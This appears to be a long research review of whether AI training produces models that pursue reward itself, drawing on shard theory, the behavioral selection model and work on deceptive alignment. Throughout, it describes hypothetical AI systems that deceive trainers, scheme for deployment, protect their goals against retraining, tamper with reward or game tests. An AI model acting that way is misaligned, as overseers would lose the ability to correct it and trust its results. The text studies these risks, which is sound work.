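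*Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* argues that in many systems, a slow outer process that measures what actually matters restrains a faster inner one that may be aimed at the wrong thing. Correction then depends on the outer process keeping up with the inner one. Once people could plan, they could change how they lived within a generation, while natural selection still needed hundreds of generations to respond.

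The defenders point out that humans spent most of their history as hunter-gatherers, fully exposed to natural selection, and they expect AI to go through a similar period in which it can plan but can't yet resist training. The critics draw the opposite lesson, because all that exposure left humans able to plan for almost any purpose. People also disagree about how far humans pursue fitness, and *humans aren't fitness maximizers* mentions pushback against its title claim.

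For an AI, the period ends when it can influence its own training, perhaps by breaking out of the training process or by deliberately scoring well to avoid being changed. The defenders suggest, as a thought experiment, running the training in encrypted form so that the AI couldn't tamper with the software. This would give gradient descent longer to correct the planner's goal. But the critics note that an AI can also protect its goals if it stops trying new behaviour, perhaps even by accident, because training then has no better alternative to strengthen. They imagine a case in which it would take a trillion varied episodes to give an AI exactly the right goal, but the AI settles on a proxy during the first million and learns to protect it. The defenders need most of the correction to happen while the planner is still too weak to interfere.

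## The case that a planner pursues the reward process itself

Varied training removes a goal only if pursuing it lowers reward in some episode. The boat AI loses reward if it looks for buoys to pass in a race that has none. Even trying to win loses reward if a faulty timer gives the prize to the boat that came second. Trying to get a high score never lowers reward, provided the AI correctly works out how its engineers score it. Some researchers therefore expect varied training to make the planner pursue a high score instead of the original objective it was supposed to learn.

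### One goal for every environment

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) treats a trained AI as a collection of "cognitive patterns", computations that influence what it does. Training strengthens the patterns that led to rewarded actions. One pattern might make a robot grab any trash it sees, while another might favour the action it predicts will earn the most reward.

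A model trained to fix programs, summarize reports and answer chemistry questions could learn a separate goal for each task, such as passing tests, covering the main points and matching the answer key. Or it could learn one goal that fits all of them, which is to score well. When engineers add a new kind of task, none of the separate goals applies, but the general goal still does if the model can work out how they will score the task. Success on any task then strengthens the general goal, whereas only success on programming tasks strengthens the goal of passing tests. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this to the way language models learn both general patterns in text and particular passages. Training strengthens the general patterns more because they help with every passage.

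To work out how it will be scored, the model needs a good world model, including the knowledge that it is an AI in training and that hidden tests often decide the score on a programming task. Researchers call such knowledge *situational awareness*. Models have more of it as they become more capable, so if the argument is right, better planners should seek reward more.

Apollo Research points out that adding more varied episodes may not remove reward-seeking, because a model that predicts the grader correctly earns full reward in those too. If the grader has flaws, such as a faulty test, training even works against the intended goal.

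This argument also fits a "kludge", Mallen and Shlegeris's term for a mixture of narrower motives, which can score just as well as reward-seeking if the mixture suits the training tasks. Developers who use only a few scoring methods might get a model with one motive for each method and no general interest in reward.

### How much variety it takes

*Physics of RL* (2026) presents a toy model of when the general goal dominates. On each attempt, the AI either reasons about reward or uses a task-specific skill. Training makes the better-scoring approach more common, and each approach improves with use.

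A simplified version with invented numbers shows why variety matters. Suppose that on a new kind of task, reasoning about the grader earns 0.6 points on average and task-specific habits earn 0.5. Each round of training multiplies the odds of reasoning about the grader by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. After ten rounds the habits catch up, and the odds stop rising. If the engineers then introduce another kind of task, the habits start again at 0.5, but the tendency to reason about the grader carries over. After k kinds of task, the odds are

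initial odds × 1.2¹⁰ᵏ

If the initial odds are 1 to 1,000, one kind of task raises them only to about 6 to 1,000, and the AI will rarely think about the grader. Four kinds raise them to about 1.5 to 1. If the initial odds are 1 to 1,000,000, eight kinds of task are needed to pass even odds.

The result assumes that reasoning about reward helps on average, and that it carries over to new tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. Neither assumption is obvious. One reader of the post pointed out that arithmetic, which has nothing to do with reward, probably carries over well too. Another suggested that reward-seeking might be "parasitic" on ordinary skill. A model that can't program won't satisfy a programming grader, however well it understands the grader, and once it can program, thinking about the grader may add little. Reasoning about reward helps most clearly when the grader checks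 something the instructions leave out or accepts something they forbid.

### A learner inside the trained network

Turner argues that reward shapes an AI's values without becoming its goal. He had in mind simple training methods that only make rewarded actions more likely, and don't model the environment or plan how to get reward. Gwern replies that the network these methods train may do both.

Engineers could train a network to choose between two levers, one of which usually gives a point. If the network has no inputs, it learns only to choose one lever, say the left. If the engineers then stop training it and switch which lever usually gives the point, it keeps choosing left. But if they use the same method to train a network that has a memory and receives its past rewards as input, and they switch the levers from time to time during training, the network can learn to notice a switch. After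 several tries without a point, it changes levers, even though the engineers have stopped adjusting its parameters.

The network behaves as if it were calculating the odds that the levers have been swapped. Suppose the good lever gives a reward 80% of the time and the bad one 20%, and the odds that the engineers have just swapped them are 1 to 1,000. A miss on the lever that had been good is four times as likely after a swap, so five misses in a row raise the odds to 4⁵/1,000, slightly better than even. If the engineers add a light that shows which lever is currently the good one, the network can learn to switch levers without missing a reward first.

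Natural selection is also a simple method that doesn't plan, yet it produced people who plan how to win at Go. So the fact that a training method doesn't model or pursue reward is weak evidence about whether the systems it trains will.

The lever example shows that such a learner is possible, but not that one is likely in a language model. The engineers gave the network a running record of its rewards, whereas a language model usually has to infer its score from the task. The network could also behave in much the same way by following a short rule, "change levers after several losses", without any model of the environment. And a network that follows the payouts from one lever to another may not tend to break open the machine.

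Researchers may also select for systems that pursue reward. *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* accepts Turner's claim about current methods but points out that researchers are trying to build systems that earn high reward in many domains. They will keep the designs that do this best, and those could include ones that pursue reward. One commenter on the post doubted that this selection is strong enough to produce systems that pursue reward.

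### Goals close to reward

Redwood Research argues that the case for reward-seeking supports a family of goals, which it calls *fitness-seeking*. Its standard example is a model that wants high reward on the current *episode*, meaning the set of actions that share a reward. If the model writes a program and later gets a separate reward for admitting its mistakes, the two actions belong to different episodes. A model that cares only about the current episode has no reason to hide those mistakes to protect its earlier work.

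A model might instead care about how strongly training reinforces the single action it is taking. In basic reinforcement learning, that depends on the action's return, the discounted sum of the rewards that follow it:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Developers usually give language models one reward at the end of an episode, so the return on every action equals that reward. A model that cares only about the return on its current action then behaves the same as one that also cares about later actions. The two can behave differently if developers score steps separately, because an action might raise its own return while lowering a later step's score. Redwood Research thinks a model that cared only about its current action might be safer, since it would be very hard to seize power in one action.

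The third goal is to be the model that developers deploy. Developers test a high-reward model before deploying it, and may retrain or discard it if they dislike what they find. An "influence-seeker" therefore gives up reward whenever doing so improves its chance of being deployed.

An "honest test" would distinguish a model that seeks influence from one that seeks reward on the episode. Developers put the model on an isolated computer, give it control of its own training and truthfully tell it that it can set its reward to any value. Both models can predict that setting it high will probably prevent their deployment. The reward-seeker sets it to the maximum anyway, because deployment doesn't serve its goal. The influence-seeker leaves the reward alone, just as a model with the developers' aims would.

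The test works only if the model believes the offer, and it might reasonably suspect that the developers will interrupt it and train the behaviour away. Training against failures could also make the problem worse by producing a reward-seeker that no longer believes such offers, or an influence-seeker that passes the test.

An influence-seeker resembles Yudkowsky's imagined fitness maximizer in that both aim to be selected by whatever means work. But evolution has no designer whose wishes could differ from what it selects for, whereas AI developers want a useful and honest model and select one that looks useful and honest in their tests.

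### Reward as an end and as a means

Redwood Research credits the philosopher Joe Carlsmith with distinguishing between terminal and instrumental AI "training-gamers". A terminal reward-seeker wants a high score for its own sake, like an employee who wants good appraisals because she enjoys praise. An instrumental one expects a high score to help it get something else it wants, like an employee who needs a raise to buy a house. Deceptive alignment is an example of the instrumental type. Mallen and Shlegeris call a model a *schemer* if it seeks deployment as a step towards some further goal, such as long-term power.

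*Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* illustrates the instrumental case with a human captive whom aliens train to predict their writing. Whenever she gets a word wrong, they operate on her brain to make the right answer more likely. She notices that the instructor has left the answers in view and copies them, because she wants the surgery to stop. The aliens conclude that she is brilliant at prediction. But she never cared about the score itself, and once they put her to work she may be useless, or attack them. A commenter objected that the captive already has values of her own, whereas an AI would first have to acquire some other goal to have anything to protect.

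Mallen and Shlegeris give reasons for expecting both schemers, which seek reward to serve a further goal, and models that want reward itself. Almost any long-term goal could motivate a model to score well, so there are many more ways to be a schemer than to want reward itself. But a schemer has to work out why scoring well serves its goal, which takes time and earns no extra reward in training. It must also be ready to stop pursuing reward when it finds a better way to reach that goal. If no better way appears during training, that readiness may fade, leaving a model that wants reward for its own sake.

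Apollo Research counts both instrumental and terminal reward-seekers as reward-seeking, because they behave alike while a grader is scoring them. Once the grader's scores no longer affect it, an instrumental reward-seeker has no reason to keep scoring well and can pursue its underlying goal. It's less clear what a terminal one would do, since there may be no score to pursue. Redwood Research thinks it might act as though it were still in training, in case it is.

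Neither goal is certain to last. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) acknowledges that the model omits the effect of reflection on an AI's motives, which "might be the dominant cause". A planner that wanted only reward on the current episode would have little reason to preserve that desire in its future self.

### Seeking food and seeking the score

*Thou Art Godshatter* describes the first human planners as pursuing events such as eating, whereas a reward-seeking model pursues the scoring, whatever event the engineers have chosen to score. A planner that pursues the event and one that pursues the reward will behave the same way as long as that event always earns the reward and nothing else does. For example, if a grader always rewards passing tests, and the model can't pass them dishonestly or alter its score, a model that aims to pass tests will write the same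 programs as one that aims for high scores.

A reward-seeker and a model whose goal is to pass tests behave differently when engineers change the scoring. Suppose the engineers start scoring programs only on readability and tell both models about the change. The reward-seeker immediately starts writing readable programs, even if it has never earned reward for one. The other model keeps trying to pass the tests until training changes its goal.

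Pursuing the measurements behind a reward and pursuing the reward signal itself also lead to different behavior when a model can get the score without the event it is meant to track. Steven Byrnes, commenting on *Physics of RL*, imagined engineers rewarding an AI according to a user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps. A planner that pursued those measurements might force the user to exercise forever. One that pursued the signal would set its own reward to infinity and stop anyone from changing it back, which researchers call *wireheading*, by analogy with animals that work to stimulate their own brains. The post's author replied that "reward-seeking" in the toy model covers several ideas of reward, including what the grader wants, what will update the network and a number stored in memory. A model that thinks about the grader may therefore never try to tamper with its score.

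In Yudkowsky's account, a new planner could use existing reward circuits that responded to a stable set of events. A language model's grader is usually outside the network, and the events it rewards differ from task to task. The case for reward-seeking therefore has to rest on the advantage of a single goal that applies to every task, and on a world model good enough to identify what that goal requires, rather than on an existing drive.

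Tampering with reward also has different consequences under evolution and AI training. A woman who found a drug that triggered her reward circuits would learn to take more of it, but if she neglected food and children, natural selection would work against the genes that inclined her to take it. An AI that raises the number used in its training is reinforced for doing so, unless its developers notice and intervene. Mallen and Shlegeris point out that changing only a copy of the number in a log file would not be reinforced, so training strengthens an interest in that copy only when the best way to raise it is to do well on the task.

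### Whether a model represents reward at all

The main objection is that a model can earn high reward without any concept of reward. *Physics of RL* describes an extreme case in which the model memorizes a good action for every training environment. A less extreme model might have learned thousands of useful habits, none of which refers to a grader. Training can't strengthen reasoning about reward if the model never tries it. Mallen and Shlegeris accept that current models finish training without trying some of the tricks that would have raised their scores.

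Defenders reply that today's language models don't have to discover the concept through reinforcement, because they have already read about graders, tests and reward in the text they learned to predict. Apollo Research cites evidence that models also use this knowledge in training. Anthropic found signs of grader awareness in the internal activity of its model Claude Opus 4.8 in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. Anthropic also found that steering a later model, Claude Fable 5, away from its internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward.

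The steering result is the stronger evidence because it shows that the representation affected what Fable 5 did. But a model that wanted to help its users could also score worse without the representation, if it had been using its knowledge of the grader to decide how to format an answer or which requirements to check. To test whether a model's goal is the score, researchers have to change what it believes the grader rewards while its users want something else, as Apollo Research has done.

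## The case that reward shapes values without becoming the goal

Training can strengthen a system's reasoning about reward only if the system already does some. Alex Turner argued in a 2022 essay that most trained systems would reason very little about reward while their values were forming, and so would come to care about other things. He objected to researchers' habit of treating reward as the goal by definition. Sutton and Barto's textbook, for example, describes reinforcement learning as learning to act "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". Turner thought the word "reward" encouraged this mistake because it suggests something pleasant that anyone would want, and he proposed "cognition-updater" instead.

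### What the robot was thinking

Reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, whether or not they were about reward. For example, a man goes out for pizza with his friends, and the taste triggers a reward signal. If he was thinking that it would be fun to see his friends and that the pizza place was close, those thoughts will come more readily next week. If he was thinking that pizza would activate his reward circuits, the signal strengthens that thought instead, and after enough pizzas he may care about reward for its own sake. Turner accepts that some people do care about reward this way but doesn't expect it to be the main thing most learners care about.

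He applies this to a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts trash in a can. The simple training methods he had in mind adjust a network by a rule like this one:

Δθ = α R ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the network takes action a in situation s, θ is the network's adjustable numbers, R is the reward and α sets the step size. The gradient, ∇ log π, gives the direction that would make the action more likely. The reward only determines how far to move in that direction, so numbers in θ that didn't affect the action don't change.

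A toy version with invented numbers shows why the robot's thoughts matter. The robot considers one plan at a time and carries it out with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂))

where x₁ is 1 if it expects the plan to put trash in the can, and x₂ is 1 if it expects the plan to get the button pressed. Otherwise each is 0. Both weights start at 0, so p starts at 0.5. With α = 1 and R = 1, each press of the button raises w₁ by (1 − p)x₁ and w₂ by (1 − p)x₂.

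If the robot has never noticed the button, x₂ is 0. The first time it puts trash away, w₁ rises to 0.5 and w₂ stays at 0. After many successes, it will carry out almost any plan that puts trash in the can. If it later learns about the button and considers pressing it, that plan scores 0 because training has left w₂ at 0.

If a robot knew about the button from the start, both of its weights would rise to 0.5 after its first success, and pressing the button itself would already appeal to it.

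The robot that learned about the button late isn't entirely safe. With a score of 0, it would still press the button half the time it thought of doing so, and one press would start to raise w₂. Turner therefore advises keeping the button away from the robot until it can predict how pressing it would change the robot. By then the robot cares about trash, and it can foresee that a few presses would turn it into a robot that presses buttons and leaves trash on the ground. That outcome is bad by its current values, so it leaves the button alone. Quintin Pope, who developed these ideas with Turner, noted that the robot might still seize the button to stop anyone from changing its values, but it would then be seeking power rather than reward.

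Real networks don't consider plans one at a time, and Turner grants that the changes training makes to them may not correspond to thoughts anyone could put into English. He is more confident that selection for high reward doesn't settle whether a network will pursue reward, because training that selects for reward selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies it, such as trash going into the can.

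### Many values and one planner

Turner and Pope developed this account of reward into *shard theory*. A shard is a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in particular circumstances. CHAI, the Berkeley research centre where Turner was a postdoc, summarises the theory in *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022). Its example is a friend's smile, which rewards the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. With enough repetition, this produces a friendship shard that influences what the person does around friends. Other shards form in the same way around food, work or pets. As the person learns to plan, all her shards can use the same planning ability, and her actions are a kind of compromise among them.

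Pope told AXRP (2023), a podcast on AI safety research, that values affect planning in two ways: they make some plans more likely to come to mind, and they rank the plans that do. When people are asked how to get someone's mother out of a burning building, they think first of firefighters carrying her out and don't think of an explosion that throws her body clear, although that would also get her out. On this view, a planner's values influence which plans it considers, rather than being applied only after a neutral search.

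The planner therefore inherits whatever values earlier rewards produced, and these may match neither the rewarded events nor the original objective. Suppose engineers want a park that people enjoy, and they reward a robot when trash lands in the can. The robot comes to value litter-free grass. Once it can plan well, it locks the gates so that nobody can come in and litter. Trash then stops landing in the can, which was the rewarded event, and nobody enjoys the park.

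Which value forms also depends on the learner's history. Turner imagines a simple circuit that rewards sugar. A child who can trigger it only with lollipops will come to like lollipops. The same would be true of chocolate, or of electrical stimulation of the taste buds, if that were the only trigger. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, the first human planners work out how to get existing reinforcers such as calories. In shard theory, by contrast, the reinforcers first create attachments to particular things, and the planner pursues those things.

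This step also makes the planner's behaviour harder to predict. Some shards may be little more than if-then habits, so the planner has to interpret them before it can pursue them, and it may misinterpret them. It may also decide that one shard is harming the rest and try to weaken it.

A 2024 critique, *shard theory is it true for humans*, compares shard theory with research in psychology and neuroscience. It finds that the theory's emphasis on context resembles known forms of learning such as conditioning, but that the theory neglects top-down influences, which may make value learning less local. For instance, a woman who becomes convinced that eating meat is wrong may lose interest in dozens of dishes at once, although none of them has become less rewarding to eat. Reward could still explain her earlier tastes, but it could explain this change only if it also shaped the values she reasoned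 from.

### One person's lifetime as the better comparison

If reward shapes values in this way, human evolution may be the wrong comparison for AI training. Turner thinks researchers should focus on how a person's reward system produces their values, and much less on how evolution produced people. Most people don't want to spend their lives stimulating their own reward circuits, so something other than reward must be guiding them, and he thinks trained AI systems could turn out similarly.

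Pope's version of the claim starts from the fact that evolution affects a person's values only indirectly. Someone who knows how a woman's brain learns, what it finds rewarding and what surroundings she grew up in can learn nothing more about her values from how evolution produced that brain. Gradient descent changes a network's computations directly, as learning does in a brain. There are also billions of people to study, each with a slightly different brain and upbringing, while the human species evolved only once. As evidence about how trained systems acquire values, Pope gave human learning roughly 60% of the weight and human evolution roughly 4%. He later moved much of the weight to results from machine learning.

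He credits Turner with another reason to discount evolution. Selection can favour a trait only if individuals differ in it. No early human had the concept of fitness, so none could come to value it, and individuals therefore did not differ in whether they valued it.

Byrnes had made a similar argument in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (artificial general intelligence). He expects developers to tune their systems by automated trial and error, which looks a little like evolution. But he expects people to design most of the learning algorithm being tuned and to understand how it works.

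Pope is fairly hopeful that learned values can remain recognizable as capability grows. He thinks that someone who grew up loving dogs and then gained enormous power would be very unlikely to wipe dogs out, though he concedes that many people would ruin themselves through reckless self-modification if they could. In the AXRP interview he said that the best way to give an AI human values is to copy, as far as possible, the process that forms them in people. He compared this to copying a painting by hand, which reproduces the colours less exactly than a photograph but may also reproduce the texture of the paint, which the photographer never thought to record.

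One critic replied that human reward circuits hardly change, whereas AI developers have to search for a suitable reward function, a process that looks more like evolution. Pope answered that people blind from birth lack every reward that depends on sight and still develop ordinary human values, so the way values form can't be very sensitive to the exact rewards. This is good evidence that people can develop ordinary values without one group of rewards, but it is weaker evidence about an AI with an entirely different set, because blind people keep all the others.

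Another critic questioned whether a person who turns down pleasure has failed to meet any objective. Engineers usually design reinforcement learning to produce high total reward, but evolution tuned human reward signals according to the responses they actually produced, and never needed anyone to maximize them. If so, the fact that people don't maximize their reward is weaker evidence that an AI won't.

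### "Won't" and "won't necessarily"

Byrnes agreed with much of Turner's essay but would have changed its central claim from "the agent won't try to maximize reward" to "the agent won't *necessarily*" do so. Early in training, finishing the task and getting the reward usually coincide, so an agent could come to want either one, or both to different degrees. Byrnes thinks it is hard to predict which. Turner's argument supports only the weaker claim. It shows that a desire for reward needs an explanation, but it can't rule out that a particular kind of training would explain it.

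A program pursues reward by design if engineers write it to predict the outcome of every available move, score each outcome with an explicit reward function and take the move with the highest total. Turner limited his argument to training methods without such a planner. He made an exception for AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans to maximize its reward, and suspected that the deciding factor is how much of a system's computation goes into explicit search.

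Other critics pointed to theorems which guarantee that certain learning algorithms eventually learn the behaviour that earns the most reward. In one such algorithm, value estimates spread back from a reward to every place that leads to it. If cocaine on the other side of the world were rewarding enough, the learner would eventually set off to get it. But the theorems assume that the learner tries everything, and a real agent that did so would soon die, in Byrnes's example by dropping an anvil on its own head. Any practical agent must explore selectively. One with foresight can refuse a first dose of a drug because it doesn't want to become an addict, so it may never receive the reward that would have changed its values.

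This defence works best when seeking reward conflicts with doing the task only in a few obvious situations. A person can avoid cocaine without giving up much else. But when human raters score a language model's answers, the model can nearly always do slightly better by considering what the rater will like, so there is no single situation to avoid. Byrnes replied that a slightly higher reward isn't always decisive, because other features of training, such as penalties that keep a network simple, may favour a different goal. That is true, but the outcome then depends on details of the training method, which Turner's general argument doesn't address.

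An agent can also protect its values by seeking reward. For example, an agent might want raspberries but expect its trainers to reward it for picking blueberries. It might avoid blueberries so that it never learns to want them, or pick them so that training doesn't change its values. Byrnes thinks the better choice depends on when learning happens. The agent should avoid blueberries if each reward immediately strengthens the desires behind the last action, as in a brain, but pick them if training keeps or alters the whole system according to its score at the end of an episode.

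Turner calls a system a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. In a footnote, he guesses that most people would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over pizza without the pleasure. He doesn't equate pleasure with the reward signal, and he expects reward to be a minor value for most learners. Still, if his guess is right, people often eat pizza as a means to an experience, which is closer to reward-seeking than his main argument suggests.

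### The 2025 reassessment

By 2025, language models were often cheating on programming tasks, and people asked Turner whether this proved him wrong. In December 2025 he answered that it didn't, because "reward hacking" covers two kinds of behaviour. In *specification gaming*, a model meets the literal terms of a task in a way nobody intended, for instance by writing the expected test answers into its program. In *reward optimization*, a model tries to increase the reward number as an end in itself, perhaps by rewriting the function that computes it. Turner said that nearly everything researchers had observed was specification gaming. Writing as TurnTrout, he had already criticized researchers for comparing models that cheat with people who cheat for money. He argued that those people already wanted money, whereas a model doesn't start out wanting reward, and that a model that hacks its tests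 is aiming to pass them.

Turner cited an Anthropic experiment that gradually nudged Claude towards altering its own reward function. Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. The low rate fits his view, but it would also fit a model that wanted reward and rarely thought of tampering. He also warned that behaviour is a poor guide to motives. Even a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may be using "reward" loosely, repeating what it has read about AIs, seeking reward to get something else, or wanting reward itself. Researchers have since found ways to tell some motives apart, and OpenAI has made models choose between what a grader rewards and what the developer prefers.

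Turner has withdrawn one of his 2022 arguments. He had reasoned that reward could become a system's main goal only if training strengthened thoughts about it early, when the system would not yet know what reward was. This still seems right for children, who love their friends long before they hear of dopamine. But a language model has read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen those thoughts from the start. Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than he did then. He adds that models may have absorbed the stereotype that smart AIs always chase reward, and that developers could probably instil the goal just by asking for it.

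He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce a reward optimizer on its own. To prove him wrong, a model would have to choose reward over completing the task more than 70% of the time across varied tasks, without training or instructions aimed at that result. It would also have to act on the reward signal itself, for example by tampering with it or deceiving the grader. A model that studied its grader and honestly produced whatever scored best would not disprove the prediction, although the case for reward-seeking is largely about such models.

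Several commenters thought the distinction mattered less than Turner claimed. One suggested that the goal of a model like OpenAI's o3 is to "solve the task", but that its concept of the task is closer to what training rewards than to what users intend, and can include tampering with test code. Such a model could be dangerous for much the same reasons as one whose goal was reward itself. Another noted that deployed models usually have no reward number to overwrite. Others replied that future models may keep learning after deployment, and that developers would have to put more effort into securing the reward function against a true reward optimizer.

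The distinction can also be hard to apply. One commenter recalled a model that was supposed to make a program run faster but instead overwrote the timer to report zero. Byrnes classified this as specification gaming, since a timer supplies information to the reward function much as a camera would, but he agreed there are probably borderline cases.

The sharpest disagreement was over why people avoid drugs. Turner thinks they refuse because they care about other things and want to go on caring about them. One commenter thought many people would stimulate their reward circuits if they could do so reliably, and that they avoid drugs mainly because drugs are a bad way to get reward in the long run. Both explanations predict that most people will turn down cocaine, but they differ on whether people would accept a method that delivered the reward for life and did no harm.

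## Whether reusing existing rewards is simpler than specifying the target

Yudkowsky's claim that serving the existing rewards was "vastly simpler" than building a fitness maximizer depends on how one measures simplicity. One could count the small changes needed to turn the existing system into the new one, measure the length of the goal's description, or measure the computation a planner needs each time it acts on the goal.

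Measures of simplicity can disagree. Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote the 2019 paper on learned optimization, compared a planner on AXRP in 2021 with a table that lists the right action for every situation. The table is enormous but quick to use, while the planner is short to describe but slow to run. He added that there are no really good measures of simplicity for neural networks. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) distinguishes two measures that people often confuse: how long a network's algorithm would be if rewritten as an ordinary program, and how many of the network's parameters it uses. Carlsmith mostly uses the parameter count. Program length depends on the programming language, whereas a goal that uses fewer parameters clearly leaves more available for other ways of increasing reward.

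### Pointing to a concept or defining one

As a toy example with invented numbers, suppose a planner's world model contains 2²⁰ concepts, a little over a million, each with its own address. Twenty yes-or-no choices pick out one address, so pointing to a concept takes 20 bits. This is true of "ice cream", "the score on this test" and "what the engineers want", however hard they would be to define, because the world model already contains the definitions.

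If the target isn't in the world model, something has to add its definition. If the definition combines 50 existing concepts, naming them takes 50 × 20 = 1,000 bits, and specifying how they fit together takes more. Connecting the planner to existing drives takes much less information. The drives already respond to sugar and fat, so one link from their output to the planner is enough.

Reusing the drives therefore saves over 1,000 bits if the target is missing from the world model, but at most 20 if the model contains it. Twenty bits is very little for gradient descent. Carlsmith imagines that unwanted goals outnumber wanted ones by 2¹⁰⁰ to one. If each training step can at least halve the possibilities, 100 extra steps are enough to find a wanted goal, and a large training run may have more than a million. By the same reasoning, about 20 extra steps would make up for a 20-bit advantage, so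 it would matter only if the competing goals earned almost the same reward.

The example assumes all addresses are equally long. A more efficient scheme gives shorter addresses to concepts the system uses more often, so a concept that accounts for a fraction p of all uses has an address of −log₂ p bits. The address is about 10 bits long for a concept that accounts for a thousandth of uses, and about 23 bits for one that accounts for a ten-millionth.

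### Why evolution faced the expensive case

Human ancestors had no concept of inclusive genetic fitness that evolution could have made their goal. Hubinger and colleagues argue that to pursue fitness, people would have needed an inborn model of DNA and of everything that affects fitness, because early humans couldn't have worked these out from what they saw and felt. Inborn models of food and pain can be short because they relate directly to the senses.

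The genome may be unable to refer to a learned concept, even one that every adult has. Alex Turner argued this in 2022 by comparing the genome to an engineer who wants an AI to value trees. The AI will learn what a tree is, but before training the engineer can't tell which parts of the network will encode the concept, and so can't write code that connects it to the AI's goals. People's concepts of death, family and status probably form in the cortex in the same unpredictable way. The layout of the cortex is dramatically different in people born blind, so a gene that tied caring to a fixed place in the cortex can't explain why blind people also care about others. Genes can more easily use signals that arrive at predictable places. For example, a simple circuit that receives signals from the retina could detect a cute face and trigger reward.

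One critic suggested that the genome could get around this by carrying compressed descriptions of a few trees and, once the brain has developed, connecting a drive to whichever neuron responds to them most strongly. Ducklings seem to use an even shorter rule. In a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger describes a duckling that has no inborn idea of a mother and attaches itself to the first thing it sees. Turner has become less sure of his own argument, raising his estimate of the chance that genes can reach several such concepts from 3% in August 2022 to 30% in October 2024, after researchers found a way to steer some of a network's learning into a chosen region. But neither the tree descriptions nor the duckling's rule would have worked for fitness, because fitness has no appearance to recognize.

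Building a planner that pursues fitness also takes more changes than building one that pursues existing rewards. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a planner serving a proxy only has to predict how its actions affect the proxy. A planner serving the original objective also has to predict how the proxy affects the objective, and this second ability is useless until the first is in place. Local search therefore tends to produce proxy-serving planners first.

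A partial definition of fitness helps nobody, so selection wouldn't keep it. This may have been a bigger obstacle than the definition's length. If selection could add one useful bit per generation, it would need only 1,000 generations, or about 25,000 years, to build the definition in the toy example.

Acting on fitness directly would also have taken a lot of computation. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a child who cares only about spreading its genes. To see why it should avoid stubbing its toe, the child would have to work out that doing so slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later. A child that dislikes pain can skip this calculation, because natural selection has already made injuries that tend to reduce reproduction painful.

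In human evolution, existing rewards do better than fitness on all three measures. Their advantage over a strong new desire for children is less clear, because people sense a baby's face and cry as directly as they taste sugar.

### A stored goal and a pointer

In his talk, Hubinger asks how an AI could come to do exactly what its engineers want throughout training. He uses an analogy from Buck Shlegeris in which God is looking for people who follow the Bible. Jesus follows it because he already wants everything God wants. Martin Luther wants to do whatever the Bible says, so he studies it. Blaise Pascal would rather do mathematics, but he follows the Bible to stay out of hell.

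An AI like Jesus stores the goal directly. Suppose engineers train it to collect gold coins, and it begins with a crude coin detector that sometimes responds to other round gold objects. Training has to correct these mistakes one at a time, and each correction improves performance less than the one before. Meanwhile, the AI's world model has acquired an accurate concept of a gold coin, because planning well requires one. An AI like Luther has a pointer to that concept instead of the detector. The pointer only has to specify where the concept is in the world model, whereas a directly stored goal has to include a full description of what the engineers want.

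The pointer still has to refer to the right target. Hubinger mentions an AI that might learn to do whatever a particular human says, whatever Bob, the head of the company, says, or whatever is stored in some computer's memory. These nearly always match what the engineers want, so training rarely penalizes a pointer to the wrong one. Similarly, a duckling raised by people can imprint on them instead of on its mother.

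Hubinger thinks a deceptively aligned AI, like Pascal, is the easiest to reach. Training doesn't change the crude coin detector, but extends the goal from coins in this episode to coins forever. The AI then uses its existing planning ability to work out that it should please its trainers for now. A schemer's goal can be very short to describe, but acting on it takes extra reasoning.

Critics object that the deceptive AI also has to find the engineers' aim in its world model to act on it, so it needs much the same pointer as an honest AI, which shares the aim. A commenter on *Does SGD produce deceptive alignment* argued that the honest AI only has to understand the aim and point to it, while the deceptive one must also have a long-term goal and know that it is in training by about the time it understands the aim.

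Carlsmith doubts that gradient descent could make the change in small steps. Caring about coins slightly further into the future might earn the AI no extra reward until it looks far enough ahead for pretending to be worthwhile. Training has also been pushing the AI towards the intended goal from the start, so an AI that wants round gold things may need only a small correction to want gold coins. These are good reasons to doubt that deception is the easiest route, but they don't solve the problem of telling Bob's wishes from the engineers'.

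### What a language model already contains

Language models, by contrast, are trained on text about people's wishes and about graders before their reward training begins. Carlsmith points out that an AI that understands its own training could represent any of the candidate goals, so in the toy example each takes 20 bits to specify.

Gradient descent also avoids the obstacle that Turner described for genes, because nobody has to specify in advance where a concept is in the network. It changes whichever parameters affected the output. If the model's concept of what the user wants helped produce a rewarded answer, training can strengthen the connection from that concept to the answer, wherever the concept is.

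Research on *emergent misalignment* suggests that a very small change can have broad effects. In these experiments, researchers train a model on a narrow task and find that it misbehaves on unrelated questions too. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), this happens even when they train only a single rank-1 adapter, which changes the output of one part of the network from Wh to

Wh + b(a·h)

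Here h is the incoming activity, W is the network's existing grid of numbers, and a and b are lists of numbers that training adjusts. The adapter measures how far h points in direction a and adds a proportional amount of direction b. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has almost 17 million numbers, while the adapter has 8,192. The adapter is about the closest equivalent in a real network to the toy example's single link.

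An adapter that small has little room for new definitions, so the broad change probably draws on something the model already represents. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) supports this. The researchers could predict how well aligned a model's answers to each test question would be after the narrow training, using only its internal activity on those questions beforehand.

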